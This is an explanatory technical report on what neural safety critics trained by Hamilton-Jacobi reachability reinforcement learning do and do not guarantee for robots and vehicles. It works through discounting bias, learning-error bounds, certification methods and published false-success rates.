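# What safety critics learned by reachability reinforcement learning do and do not guarantee

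## What a safety critic is and what would count as a guarantee

A safety critic is a neural network that takes the current state of a machine, such as a car, a drone or a walking robot, and outputs one number. A positive number means that the machine can still avoid failure if its controller acts well from here on, and a negative number means that no choice of controls can prevent failure. Many papers use the opposite sign, but in this report positive means safe. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The number comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a part of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid a forbidden region. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, joined the two fields by altering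 the reachability equation so that standard learning algorithms could approximate its solution. They learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

The theorems behind the method concern the exact solution of that equation, but the robot uses an approximation. Most of the difficulty with safety critics comes from the difference between them.

### A car and a wall

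Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state x consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v. The brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second.

The *safety margin* g(x) is a number that is positive when a state is acceptable and negative when it is a failure. For the car, g(x) can be the distance d to the wall, which becomes negative once the bumper passes the wall's position. A positive margin does not mean that a later failure can be avoided. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has a margin of +20 but will crash, because stopping from that speed takes v²/16 = 25 metres. Fisac (2022), in the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separates the failure set (states that are unacceptable in themselves) from the unsafe set (states from which a later failure is unavoidable).

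The remaining states form the *safe set*, which contains every state from which some choice of controls avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v²/16.

The *safety value* V(x) is the worst margin along the best possible trajectory from x. The driver's best option is to brake fully, and the worst margin is then the distance left at standstill, so V(x) = d − v²/16. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the value is +5, which means the driver stops with five metres to spare. At 20 metres and the same speed, it is −5. The value is non-negative exactly on the safe set, up to boundary cases.

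Full braking is the car's *fallback policy*, the controller meant to keep the system safe when called on. A *safety filter* lets another controller pursue the task until safety is in doubt, then hands control to the fallback policy. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the simplest version. At each control step, the filter predicts the next state under the task controller's action. If V is non-negative there, even under the worst disturbance the model allows, the filter permits the action; otherwise it uses the fallback policy. With the exact V, this filter interferes as little as any correct filter can, since it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the safe set at the next step. A safety critic replaces V in this rule.

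### Why grids stop at about five dimensions

The car has a formula. Most systems have none, and the classical remedy is a grid: store one number for each of many sample states, start with V = g, and repeatedly replace every entry by

min{ g(x), max over actions of V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. Each pass extends the look-ahead by one time step, and the passes continue until the numbers stop changing. If wind or modelling error can disturb the system, a minimum over the possible disturbances goes inside the maximum.

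In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) solved a problem very close to the car's, in which an object with a position, a velocity and limited acceleration had to stay inside a box. A laptop took about a second and a half to solve it with two possible actions and a grid of 161 × 161 points, about 26,000 in all. At the same resolution, three state variables would require 4 million points, five would require 108 billion and six would require 17 trillion. At four bytes per entry, the table for five variables would fill more than 400 gigabytes.

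Coarser grids can handle slightly more state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts it at six. A drone modelled as a rigid body has twelve (position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation). The humanoid robot in the experiments of *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 37 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed, which is too many variables for any grid.

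### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Replacing the table with a neural network and training it with the same replacement rule fails because the rule also accepts false solutions. If V is −1000 at every state, the minimum of g(x) and −1000 is −1000, so the rule changes nothing, and a function that predicts failure even for parked cars counts as a solution. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant below the lowest possible margin does the same. The grid method avoids these false solutions by starting from V = g, but a network starts from random weights and lacks this protection. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) describes the same defect in critics that score state and action together.

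Fisac and colleagues removed the false solutions with a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1:

V(x) = (1−γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

The maximum selects the best action available now. The minimum takes the lower of the present margin and the best achievable future value, so a safe future cannot make up for a crash on the way to it. The discount factor γ then mixes this result with a small share of the present margin. Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1−γ, it ends immediately and only the present margin counts. An equation of this type, which defines a state's value in terms of the next state's value, is called a Bellman equation. The *safety Bellman backup* recomputes a state's value from the right-hand side of this equation.

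The factor γ makes each round of backups a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate value functions closer together. If two candidates differ by at most D at any state, their best next values also differ by at most D, and taking the minimum with the same g(x) cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γD, and adding the same term (1−γ)g(x) to both leaves it unchanged. Only one function can therefore remain unchanged by a backup. The constant −1000 is no longer a solution, because at a state with margin 20 and γ = 0.99, one backup raises it to −989.8, and later backups keep raising it. With that γ, about 460 rounds reduce any starting error to a hundredth of its size.

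Discounting changes the equation's solution slightly. Late failures count less than early ones, so the exact discounted solution can be positive at a state where failure is unavoidable. Raising γ towards 1 brings the solution closer to the true safety value but weakens the contraction at the same rate. Practitioners compromise by raising γ during training. Chen and colleagues, who used this method as their baseline, raised it from 0.9 to 0.99. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the discount is added to the backup ad hoc rather than derived from a score defined over whole trajectories.

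### How a network learns it

Learning is easier if the critic scores a state and an action together. Q(x, u) is the safety value of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V(x) is the highest Q among the available actions. Learning requires a machine or simulator to try actions on and a record of transitions, but no formula for the dynamics. Each transition holds a state, the action taken, the margin and the next state.

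Training in the style of Hsu and colleagues' reach-avoid paper uses two copies of the network. The online network changes at every step. The target network is a copy that lags behind it, which keeps the training target from shifting with every update. For each transition, the online network selects the next action it rates highest, the target network supplies the value of that action, and the equation turns that value into a target. Gradient descent then adjusts the online network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.

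If the car is at 20 metres, γ = 0.99, and the target network gives −3 for the best next action, the target is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × (−3) = −2.77. If the online network outputs +1, the difference is 3.77. This difference between the critic's value and the result of one backup is called the *Bellman residual*. Training reduces the average squared residual over sampled transitions.

This procedure never uses a whole trajectory at once. Each update carries information back one step, so a crash a hundred steps ahead affects the current state's value only through the values of the states in between. Chen and colleagues criticise one-step learning because this makes it slow and lets approximation errors travel back with the information. They instead train on the worst margin over a random number of steps.

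Picking the best next action is simple when there are four engine commands to compare, but a motor torque can take any value in a range. The usual solution is to train a second network, the actor, which outputs an action directly. The critic scores the actor's actions, and training shifts the actor towards actions with better scores. Ganai and colleagues describe how Fisac's group paired a critic of this kind with REINFORCE, an early algorithm for adjusting a policy, to control a simulated 18-dimensional jumping "half-cheetah". The trained actor is then the fallback policy.

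The learned critic and the learned actor need not agree. The maximum in the equation is the value of the best possible action, but the robot takes the action its actor has learned. A positive critic value can be correct, because some controller could keep the robot from failing, and still be useless if the learned actor does not. A state with a positive critic value from which the learned policy fails is a *false success*.

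### What the theorems cover

The guarantees rest mainly on two results. The first is the contraction property just derived, which gives the safety equation a single solution. The second is a convergence proof for tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate table entry for every pair of state and action. In the reach-avoid paper, Hsu and colleagues prove that the table converges with probability 1 to the exact discounted solution of an equation closely related to the safety equation. The proof relies on the contraction property, which the safety equation also has.

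The convergence guarantee applies only when the sets of states and actions are finite and each state-action pair leads to one definite next state. Exploration must continue indefinitely, with random starts and random actions that leave no pair out. The learning rate for each entry must shrink slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. Even then, the table converges to the discounted value of the discretised system, and the guarantee does not cover how well that system matches the real car.

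Almost none of this holds for deep learning. A network does not store a separate value for each state, so correcting its output at one state changes its output at others, including states where it was right before. Training visits a finite number of states and stops. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate and 2,000 gradient steps, which is ordinary practice but far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Nothing ensures that the network can represent the true solution, or that gradient descent would find the weights if it could. In the reach-avoid paper, Hsu and colleagues note that deep methods lack the convergence guarantee of the tabular version, and Solanki and colleagues say the same of the 2019 method. In the safety-filter review, Hsu and colleagues write that neural critics have proved useful for monitoring but that filters built on them "come with no guarantees".

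A classical bound that Akametalu and colleagues cite limits the network's error after training, but it is loose when γ is close to 1 and depends on a quantity that the training loss does not measure. If the Bellman residual is at most r in every state, the critic is within r/(1−γ) of the discounted solution everywhere. With γ = 0.99, a residual of five centimetres allows an error of five metres, which is all of the car's spare distance at 30 metres. The reach-avoid experiments used γ as high as 0.9999, which allows an error ten thousand times the residual. The bound also requires the largest residual over *all* states, while the training loss is an average over sampled ones, so the loss can be low even when the residual is large in states the samples missed.

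Better equations do not close this gap by themselves. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a backup that is meant to preserve the exact meaning of the reachable set despite the discount, but it treats reinforcement learning as a sample-based approximation to that backup, so what is learned is still approximate. The contraction theorem in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies to exact iteration on bounded functions and does not cover a trained network's weights. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) recommends provable runtime filters because data-driven controllers seldom come with formal guarantees. But a filter whose monitor is a trained network has the same problem unless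 someone adds a further check.

### Four kinds of claim

No such check guarantees safety unconditionally, and the conditions are part of the claim. Fisac's slides state a guarantee in if-then form: if the environment stays within stated limits and the system starts in a permitted state, the system never fails. Papers on safety critics use the word "safe" in four rather different claims.

| Claim | Dynamics | Disturbances | Policy |
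|---|---|---|---|
| Safe from every state in a set | A model, or bounds on its error, valid throughout the set | Always within a stated range | The controller in the proof is the one that acts |
| Safe from all but a share ε of states | The sampled simulator or machine matches the one in use | Same random pattern in sampling and in use | Frozen before the sampling starts |
| Safe from this one state | A simulator accurate along the predicted path | None, or a known bound built into the prediction | The fallback runs exactly as simulated |
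| No failures seen in tests | For the record, nothing; for any forecast, similar conditions | Only those that happened to occur | The version on test |

**Safe from every state in a set.** The usual proof uses a *control-invariant set*, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the set. If the set contains no failures and the controller always takes such an action, the system stays safe forever. A *certificate* is a checked condition that proves safety under stated assumptions, and invariance is the standard example. The car's set d ≥ v²/16 meets this condition as long as the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 5, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres, and the set includes states from which the car will crash. The robust remedy is to treat braking anywhere between 5 and 8 as a disturbance and claim only the smaller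 set d ≥ v²/10. At 20 metres per second and ten control steps a second, the car travels two metres between checks, and Hsu and colleagues warn in their safety-filter review that safety has to hold during that interval too.

A weaker version of this claim bounds the *probability* of ever failing from each state in the set, given a known distribution of disturbances. According to the same review, such a bound is suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a driverless car, because the dangerous events there are rare and a statistical assessment easily misses them.

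**Safe from all but a share ε of states.** This guarantee comes from drawing starting states independently at random, running the learned policy from each and counting the failures. If none of 688 runs fails, then with 99.9 percent confidence (β = 0.001) the policy fails from at most 1 percent of states (ε = 0.01), because a policy that failed from more than 1 percent would pass all 688 runs less than once in a thousand tries. The confidence level accounts only for chance in which states were sampled. The test is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Its weakness is that the result depends on the distribution of starting states. A filter uses its fallback mostly near the edge of the safe set, where an even sample over all states may put few points, so the failing 1 percent could lie exactly where the fallback is needed.

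**Safe from this one state.** A filter can also use simulation instead of the critic's sign. Before it allows an action, it simulates the fallback policy from the state that the action would produce and checks that the system reaches a small region already known to be safe, such as standstill for the car. This simulated trajectory is called a *rollout*. If the check fails, the fallback takes over immediately, from a state that passed the check one step earlier. A bad fallback policy reduces performance because the filter intervenes more often, but the system stays safe as long as the simulator is right. If disturbances have a known bound, the filter has to check all the trajectories they could produce, not just one. The rollout also has to reach the known safe region, because a simulation that stops after two seconds without a crash only supports a claim about those two seconds.

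**No failures seen in tests.** This claim reports what happened, and it can rest on the same runs as the claim about a share ε. But nobody drew the test conditions at random from the conditions of use, so the record can't be used to calculate how likely the next run is to fail. Test records also often depend on an unstated assumption about time. Chen and colleagues scored their humanoid critics against recordings of finite length and assumed that a robot in a safe state at the end of an episode would stay safe. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail and bias the labels. For example, a robot that would have fallen a second after the recording stopped is labeled safe.

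## A hand-solvable example of a doomed state that looks safe

A safety critic can give a positive value to a state from which a crash is certain, for two separate reasons. The discount factor shifts the exact solution of the learning equation, and training leaves the network some distance from that solution. Both errors are simple to work out by hand for a chain of states with no choices.

### A perfect critic and an unavoidable crash

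Suppose a trolley without brakes rolls along a track towards a wall. Each state has a label j, the number of control steps left before the crash. The safety margin is 1 at every state on the way and −1 at the wall, where the trolley stays. Nothing can prevent the crash, so the true safety value is −1 at every state.

The discounted safety equation has no actions to compare here, which leaves

V(j) = (1−γ) · 1 + γ min{ 1, V(j−1) }.

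At the wall the value is −1. Since V(j−1) never exceeds 1, the minimum always selects V(j−1), and the equation becomes V(j) = 1 − γ + γV(j−1). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − V(j) = γ(1 − V(j−1)). The gap between the value and 1 is therefore 2 at the wall and shrinks by a factor γ with each step away from it:

V(j) = 1 − 2γ^j.

With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.81 ten steps before the crash and −0.21 fifty steps before it. It is just above zero at 69 steps and positive at every state further out. At ten control steps a second, a perfectly trained critic gives no warning until about seven seconds before impact. With γ = 0.999, the sign changes at 693 steps.

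More training cannot help, because this is the function that training is meant to produce. The equation is still in use. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to learn task performance and safety together, and treats the states with non-negative values as a policy's safe set only "under γ → 1".

The optimism comes from the term (1−γ)g(x), which adds a small positive amount at every step before the crash. If the margin is a before the crash and −b at the crash, the same derivation gives a value of a − (a+b)γ^j for a state j steps away from the crash. A designer can move the change of sign further from the crash by increasing b, but the distance grows only logarithmically with b. Raising b from 1 to 100 moves the change from 69 steps to 460, and the network then has to fit a much wider range of values.

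Using a stricter threshold moves the first wrong verdict further from the crash but doesn't eliminate it. On the chain, trusting only states with a value above 0.9 moves it to 299 steps, and a threshold of 0.99 moves it to 528. For any threshold c below 1, the value 1 − 2γ^j eventually exceeds c, so no threshold below the maximum margin works for every j. A threshold of exactly 1 would reject the whole chain, but also every safe state whose margin ever drops below the maximum. A threshold can work if the designer knows how long an unavoidable crash can take to unfold, but the critic was supposed to make such knowledge of the dynamics unnecessary.

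The car from the previous section, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, shows the same effect with ordinary margins. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the exact discounted value at that speed is the distance to the wall minus about 22.9 metres. A car 24 metres away will crash, yet its value is about +1.1 metres. Requiring a value above 2.1 metres would fix this at 20 metres per second. But at 40 metres per second the car needs 100 metres to stop, and the discounted value is positive from about 85 metres away, so the same threshold would accept some cars that are more than ten metres too close to stop.

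### What a small learning error adds

The bound on the learning error quoted in the previous section follows from the contraction property. Let r be the largest Bellman residual at any state, and e the largest gap between the network's value W and the exact discounted solution V. One backup changes W by at most r, and the backups of W and V differ by at most γe. So e ≤ r + γe, and therefore

e ≤ r/(1−γ).

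Now suppose that the network's output on the trolley's track is 0.01 higher than the backup at every state before the wall. The error at each state is then 0.01 plus γ times the error at the next state. At j steps before the crash, it adds up to 0.01 × (1 + γ + … + γ^(j−1)), which for γ = 0.99 equals 1 − γ^j. Fifty steps before the crash, the error is 0.395, which raises the value from −0.21 to about +0.185. The value now has the wrong sign at every state 41 or more steps before the crash.

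The bound allows an error of 1 here, and the chain's error reaches about 0.67 at 110 steps. The error stops growing after that because the minimum in the backup keeps it from returning more than the present margin. For the same reason, a critic whose residual is at most r never exceeds the margin by more than r in any state, so it will not rate a state as safe if the machine has already failed there by more than r. This guarantee does little for doomed states, because their present margins are positive.

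Taking the maximum over actions favours optimistic errors, so a residual that is optimistic at every step is less contrived than it may look. If two actions both have a true value of −0.1, and each estimate is independently off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, the higher estimate is +0.1 in three cases out of four. Having one network choose the action and another score it, as in the training procedure described earlier, weakens this effect but does not remove it.

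### Why a low training loss is weak evidence

A network with a residual of 0.01 at each of 10,000 equally sampled states has an average squared loss of 0.0001. A network with a residual of 1 at one of those states and 0 at the rest has the same loss. Its largest residual is 100 times as large, so the bound allows 100 times as much error.

If that one bad state is ten steps before the crash, its exact value is −0.81, and the residual raises it to +0.19. Every state further out takes its value from the next state along the track, so they all become positive too, even though their own residuals are zero. Only the last nine states before the wall keep a negative value. If the training data miss the bad state, the measured loss is zero.

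The average loss bounds the largest residual only when every state has a known minimum share of the samples. If that share is p, the largest residual is at most √(loss/p). In a continuous state space, a single state has no share, so the later braking example needs a residual bound that holds at every state.

Raising γ reduces the error from discounting but loosens the bound on the learning error. The table gives the distance from the crash at which the chain's value first becomes positive.

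| γ | Exact solution | With a residual of +0.01 at each step | Value error the bound allows for that residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 7 steps | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 41 steps | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 87 steps | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 99 steps | 100 |

For the exact solution, each extra 9 in γ makes the warning about ten times as long. With the residual, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 12 steps. Without any discount, the value would climb from −1 by 0.01 a step and pass zero just after 100 steps, and no choice of γ can give a longer warning than that. Once γ is high, earlier warnings require a smaller residual.

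Chen and colleagues object to the discounted equation because a single number controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result. They tested the equation on a simulated humanoid robot by learning the safety value of a fixed walking policy. Their discounted baseline classified as safe 49 percent of the states that led to failure on flat ground, and about 60 percent both on rough terrain and when balls were thrown at the robot. Their method reduced these shares to 0.2, 6.5 and 6.1 percent. On the physical robot, the baseline missed 45 percent of such states in the balance task and 72 percent in the collision task, while the new method missed 20 and 31 percent.

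They attribute the baseline's failures mainly to slow one-step learning. Discounting pushes the verdicts in the same direction, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The new method is also optimistic in principle. Its parameter λ sets how many steps each training target covers, 100 on average at the main setting of 0.99. A second parameter, δ, controls how often the target also includes the network's own estimate at the end of those steps. Chen and colleagues prove that for λ below 1 the exact solution never overstates the danger, and that it reaches the true value only as λ approaches 1. On the trolley's track, with δ also at 0.99 and recordings of unlimited length, the exact solution is 1 − 2 × 0.99^j × (1 + 0.01j). It becomes positive at 167 steps, compared with 69 for the discounted equation, so the new method is an improvement but can still rate a doomed state as safe.

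### Asking for arrival instead of avoidance

Hsu and colleagues discount a different question: can the system reach a target without failing on the way? Let ℓ(x) be a target margin that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. With positive values meaning success, their equation is

V(x) = (1−γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max[ ℓ(x), max over actions of V(next state) ] }.

The important change is in the first term, which now counts an episode that ends early as a failure unless the system is already in the target. In the safety equation, such an episode counts as a success if nothing has gone wrong so far.

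The trolley never reaches a target, so its value is −1 at every state for any γ. The discount now distorts the values of states that will succeed. Suppose another trolley is j steps from a target and has a safety margin of 1 throughout. Its target margin is −1 on the way and 1 on arrival. Its exact value is 2γ^j − 1, the mirror image of the earlier result. With γ = 0.99, a trolley that will arrive safely in 69 steps or more gets a negative value.

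Hsu and colleagues prove more generally that, for every γ below 1, all states with a non-negative discounted value lie inside the true reach-avoid set. Under mild conditions, the approximation becomes arbitrarily tight as γ approaches 1. However, a system that could stay safe forever without reaching the target also gets a negative value. Standstill is a sensible target for a car, but some machines have no equally convenient place to stop. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) keeps the reach-avoid question but uses a different value function, suited to later certification (see the section on drone racing).

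Only the exact solution is guaranteed to err towards caution. If the doomed trolley again has an optimistic residual of 0.01 at each step, the reach-avoid value with γ = 0.99 rises towards zero farther from the crash but never crosses it. With γ = 0.999, the value becomes positive 106 steps before the crash.

### Backups with an exact sign

Several proposals from 2026 keep a discount, or do without one, while leaving the boundary between safe and unsafe where it belongs. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* starts from a value function that multiplies the margin at step t by γ^t and then takes the worst result along the trajectory. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. For the safety problem the backup becomes

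V(x) = min{ g(x), γ × max over actions of V(next state) }.

It is still a contraction. Its exact solution on the trolley's track is −γ^j, which is negative however far away the crash is, so discounting no longer makes a doomed state look safe.

Discounting also changes the values of safe states. If a system keeps a positive margin forever, the factor γ^t makes its future margins approach 0 without going below it. Every safe state therefore has a value of exactly 0, while a doomed state 500 steps from its crash has a value of −0.007 at γ = 0.99. Classifying a state as safe or doomed depends on distinguishing these two values.

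A small learning error can outweigh the difference. With the same optimistic residual of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the learned value on the track becomes −γ^j + (1 − γ^j), or 1 − 2γ^j. This is the exact solution of the original discounted equation, which has the wrong sign from 69 steps onward. A pessimistic residual also causes errors, because safe states have no margin above zero. If the output is below the backup by any constant amount, however small, every safe state gets a negative value. The paper notes that the contraction property need not hold once each backup is followed by fitting a network.

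Ganai and colleagues point out that the original equation coincides with a multiplicative discount of this kind if the signal only records whether a failure has occurred. In the chain, the margin is then 0 before the crash and −1 at the crash, so the formula a − (a+b)γ^j gives −γ^j. Removing the credit for good margins eliminates the optimism, but also the positive values that separated safe states from the boundary.

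In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) object to the sign-preserving backup mainly because its values shrink. They replace the infinite-horizon value with a learned sequence of sets. The first set contains every state that is not a failure. Each round then keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set. On the trolley's track, round k removes the state k steps from the crash. A network learns each set as a yes-or-no label, so the training signal for a distant crash is as strong as for a near one.

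Relabelling also stops small errors from adding up. If the network estimates a probability of 0.03 that a state belongs in the set, and the cut-off is 0.1, the state is excluded and the 0.03 is discarded before the next round. Wang and Zhang prove that the learned sets then contain no state that the exact sets exclude, assuming deterministic motion and an estimation error below the cut-off at every state still in the set. One large error can still spread, as it did from the bad state ten steps before the wall. Detecting distant crashes also takes many rounds. Wang and Zhang limited their benchmark runs to 100 rounds, and training can stop earlier when the share of retained states levels off, as it would if only a few states lay on such a long track.

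The experiment compares the two ideas on a Dubins car that must avoid a round obstacle. A Dubins car is a standard test vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The set method wrongly accepted 0.42 percent of the unsafe states, and the sign-preserving backup accepted 0.21 percent. They wrongly rejected 0.62 and 0.91 percent of the safe states, respectively. The predicted weakness did not appear, but the task could hardly have revealed it, because few crashes took longer than eight steps to become unavoidable. This follows from the learned set overlapping the reference set by more than 99 percent after only eight rounds. A third method, which uses discounted updates on recorded data, accepted no unsafe states and rejected 5.5 percent of the safe ones. Discounting tends to make a method accept more unsafe states, but other parts of the method can outweigh that effect.

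*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards over a limited number of steps, so it needs no discount to converge. On the chain, the exact value is −1 at every state that crashes within that limit. A crash even one step beyond the limit does not affect the value, and the learned value is still subject to learning error.

### Bounds for a learned safety value

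These proposals all address the error from discounting, but controlling the learning error takes a separate check after training. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) links the training loss of networks fitted to the reachability equation to the accuracy of the resulting sets.

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to values learned by reinforcement learning. The value adds up discounted costs, which are zero outside a chosen region and negative inside it, so it is negative exactly when the system can reach the region. An automated solver proves a limit on the residual throughout a bounded part of the state space, and the contraction argument turns that limit into a bound ε on the value error. A learned value below −ε therefore proves that the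 system can reach the region. The paper demonstrates the method on a double integrator, a system with just a position and a velocity.

The proof is much more useful for showing that a state can reach the region than for showing that it cannot. States that cannot reach the region have an exact value of 0, so their learned values lie between −ε and +ε, but some states that can reach it may also have learned values in that range. If the region is a failure set, the bound can identify doomed states but can hardly ever show that a state is safe. If the region is a safe place to stop, the bound can show that a state can reach safety, which is what a safety filter needs to know, provided that the value also accounts for failures on the way.

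*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value of that second kind. It gives a reward only when the system first reaches a base set safely, discounted by the number of steps taken. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state j steps from safe arrival has value 0.99^j, and a state with no safe route has value 0. If a check limits the residual to 0.001 at every state, the value error is at most 0.1, so any learned value above 0.1 proves that a safe route exists. Every state with a safe route of at most 160 steps is certain to pass this test. Safe states further away may fail it, and the filter then intervenes unnecessarily.

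## Reach-avoid Q-learning, 2021: how often the critic and its policy disagree

Hsu and colleagues (2021) proved that the exact solution of their reach-avoid equation can be too cautious but never too optimistic. They also measured how often a trained network wrongly predicts success, by comparing its predictions with what its own policy achieved. This false-success rate ranged from 6.6 percent for a single car to 23.3 percent for a pursuit game between two cars.

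### From the theorem to a trained network

The exact solution gives a negative value to every state from which all policies fail, so the paper concludes that the value function "should never wrongly predict that it can safely reach the target". Raising γ can add states to the set with non-negative values but never removes any.

In the first test, a point moved up a rectangular field at constant speed and could only drift left, drift right or go straight. It had to reach a box without touching three obstacles or the edges. Tabular Q-learning on 81 × 241 cells produced a reach-avoid set that started close around the box and grew as γ approached 1, always staying inside the true boundary, which is known from geometry. A small neural network produced a similar set, with some errors near the boundary.

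The paper also used the point to compare the new equation with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up costs over time. The ordinary method found a decent set of starting states only with a well-chosen penalty for failure, and its trajectories often passed close to the obstacles. In a second field with two thin obstacles, it failed to steer around them from the central region, even when collisions ended the training episodes. After the same 400,000 updates, the reach-avoid policy got nearly all starts right, missing only some near the top boundary.

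### Four systems and their error rates

The larger experiments began with a Dubins car that had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer circle of radius 1. In one version, the car's turning radius was 0.6 and the inner circle's radius was 0.5; in the other, they were 0.75 and 0.4.

The third system was Lunar Lander, a standard simulated spacecraft with six state variables and four engine commands. It had to reach a rectangular region without touching the terrain or the edges of the screen.

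The fourth was a game between two identical Dubins cars. The attacker tries to reach the inner circle, while the defender tries to get within 0.25 of the attacker first. The attacker also loses if it leaves the outer circle. The network scores all nine pairs of steering commands, and the value is for the case where the defender responds to the attacker's command in the most damaging way.

For each sampled state, the team ran the learned policy in the simulator and compared the outcome with the sign of the network's value. A false failure is a negative value followed by a successful run, and a false success is a positive value followed by a failed run. For the pursuit game, they combined 225 positions and 15 headings for each car, which gives 15⁶ or about 11.4 million starting states, and simulated 100 steps from each.

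| System | State variables | Training updates | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, turning radius 0.6 | 3 | 400,000 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, turning radius 0.75 | 3 | 400,000 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 5 million | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 4 million | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A trajectory gets a positive value only if it reaches the target, so an attacker still circling after 100 steps counts as having failed even if it hasn't crashed. Some of the false successes may therefore be attackers that would have reached the target with more time.

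A successful run guarantees nothing after arrival. The Dubins car with the wider turns cannot stop, and any full turn that stays inside the outer circle keeps at least 0.5 away from the centre. Its target extends only 0.4 from the centre, so a car that reaches the target must eventually leave the permitted area, yet the run counts as a success. The definition deliberately allows this because some requirements apply only until arrival. In the paper's example, a driverless car must not enter an intersection before other traffic can see it. A filter that has to keep a machine safe indefinitely needs a target where the machine can stay.

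### What the percentages are shares of

The paper does not state the denominator of the false-success rate. It calls the outcome of the run the "condition" and the sign of the critic the "predicted condition", the usual terms for a confusion matrix, which is a table that sorts predictions by whether they came true. In that usage, the denominator is the number of states from which the policy failed, so Lunar Lander's 20 percent means that the critic gave a positive value to one in five of those states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) explicitly defines its false positive rate the same way, as the proportion of unsafe episodes predicted as safe.

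Someone relying on the critic needs to know how often a positive value is wrong, which depends on how common failure is. Suppose the Lunar Lander policy fails from 300 of 1,000 sampled states. With a false-success rate of 20 percent, the critic gives positive values to 60 of these states. It also gives positive values to 96 percent of the other 700, or 672, so about 8 percent of its positive values are wrong. If the policy fails from 800 of the 1,000 states, the same rates produce 160 wrong positive values and 192 correct ones, so 45 percent are wrong.

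The false-success rate also depends on the choice of states. Adding many states in which the lander is about to hit the ground at full speed would lower the rate for the same critic, because almost any critic gets those states right.

### The best policy and the learned policy

The safety value is the value of the best possible policy, so the value of a particular policy can never be higher. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which builds on the reach-avoid work, defines the two values separately.

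A learned policy might brake at only 6 metres per second squared when the car can brake at 8. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the best policy stops with 5 metres to spare, while the learned policy needs 33.3 metres to stop and hits the wall. The value of this state is therefore +5 for the best policy and −3.3 for the learned one. A safety filter needs the learned policy's value, since that is the policy that will take over.

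If a critic's training target uses the next action that the critic rates highest, the critic moves towards the value of the best policy, whatever the current policy does. If the target uses the action that the current policy would take, the critic estimates the value of that policy. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, compared these targets in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a small test problem, the first kind of critic approached the optimal values directly, while the second improved only after its policy had improved. The first kind of critic can therefore assign values that its actor cannot yet achieve.

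Hsu and colleagues used the first kind, but without a separate actor. Their policy takes the action with the highest Q. If the critic were exact, its value would equal the policy's own discounted value, because the policy always takes the action that attains the maximum in the equation. The policy's value therefore satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution. The theorem then guarantees that the policy reaches the target from every state with a positive value. Apart from runs that a time limit cut short, the false successes in the table must therefore come from learning error.

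That error affects both the policy's choice of action and the critic's prediction, because both depend on the same estimated values. Suppose steering left would really lead to a value of +0.3 and going straight to −0.1, but the network estimates +0.1 for left and +0.2 for straight. The policy goes straight and fails where it could have succeeded, while the critic's value of +0.2 wrongly predicts success.

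### Why the maximum favours overestimates

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, as the previous section's example with two equally bad actions showed. If three actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.085 on average. The backup then carries this overestimate to earlier states.

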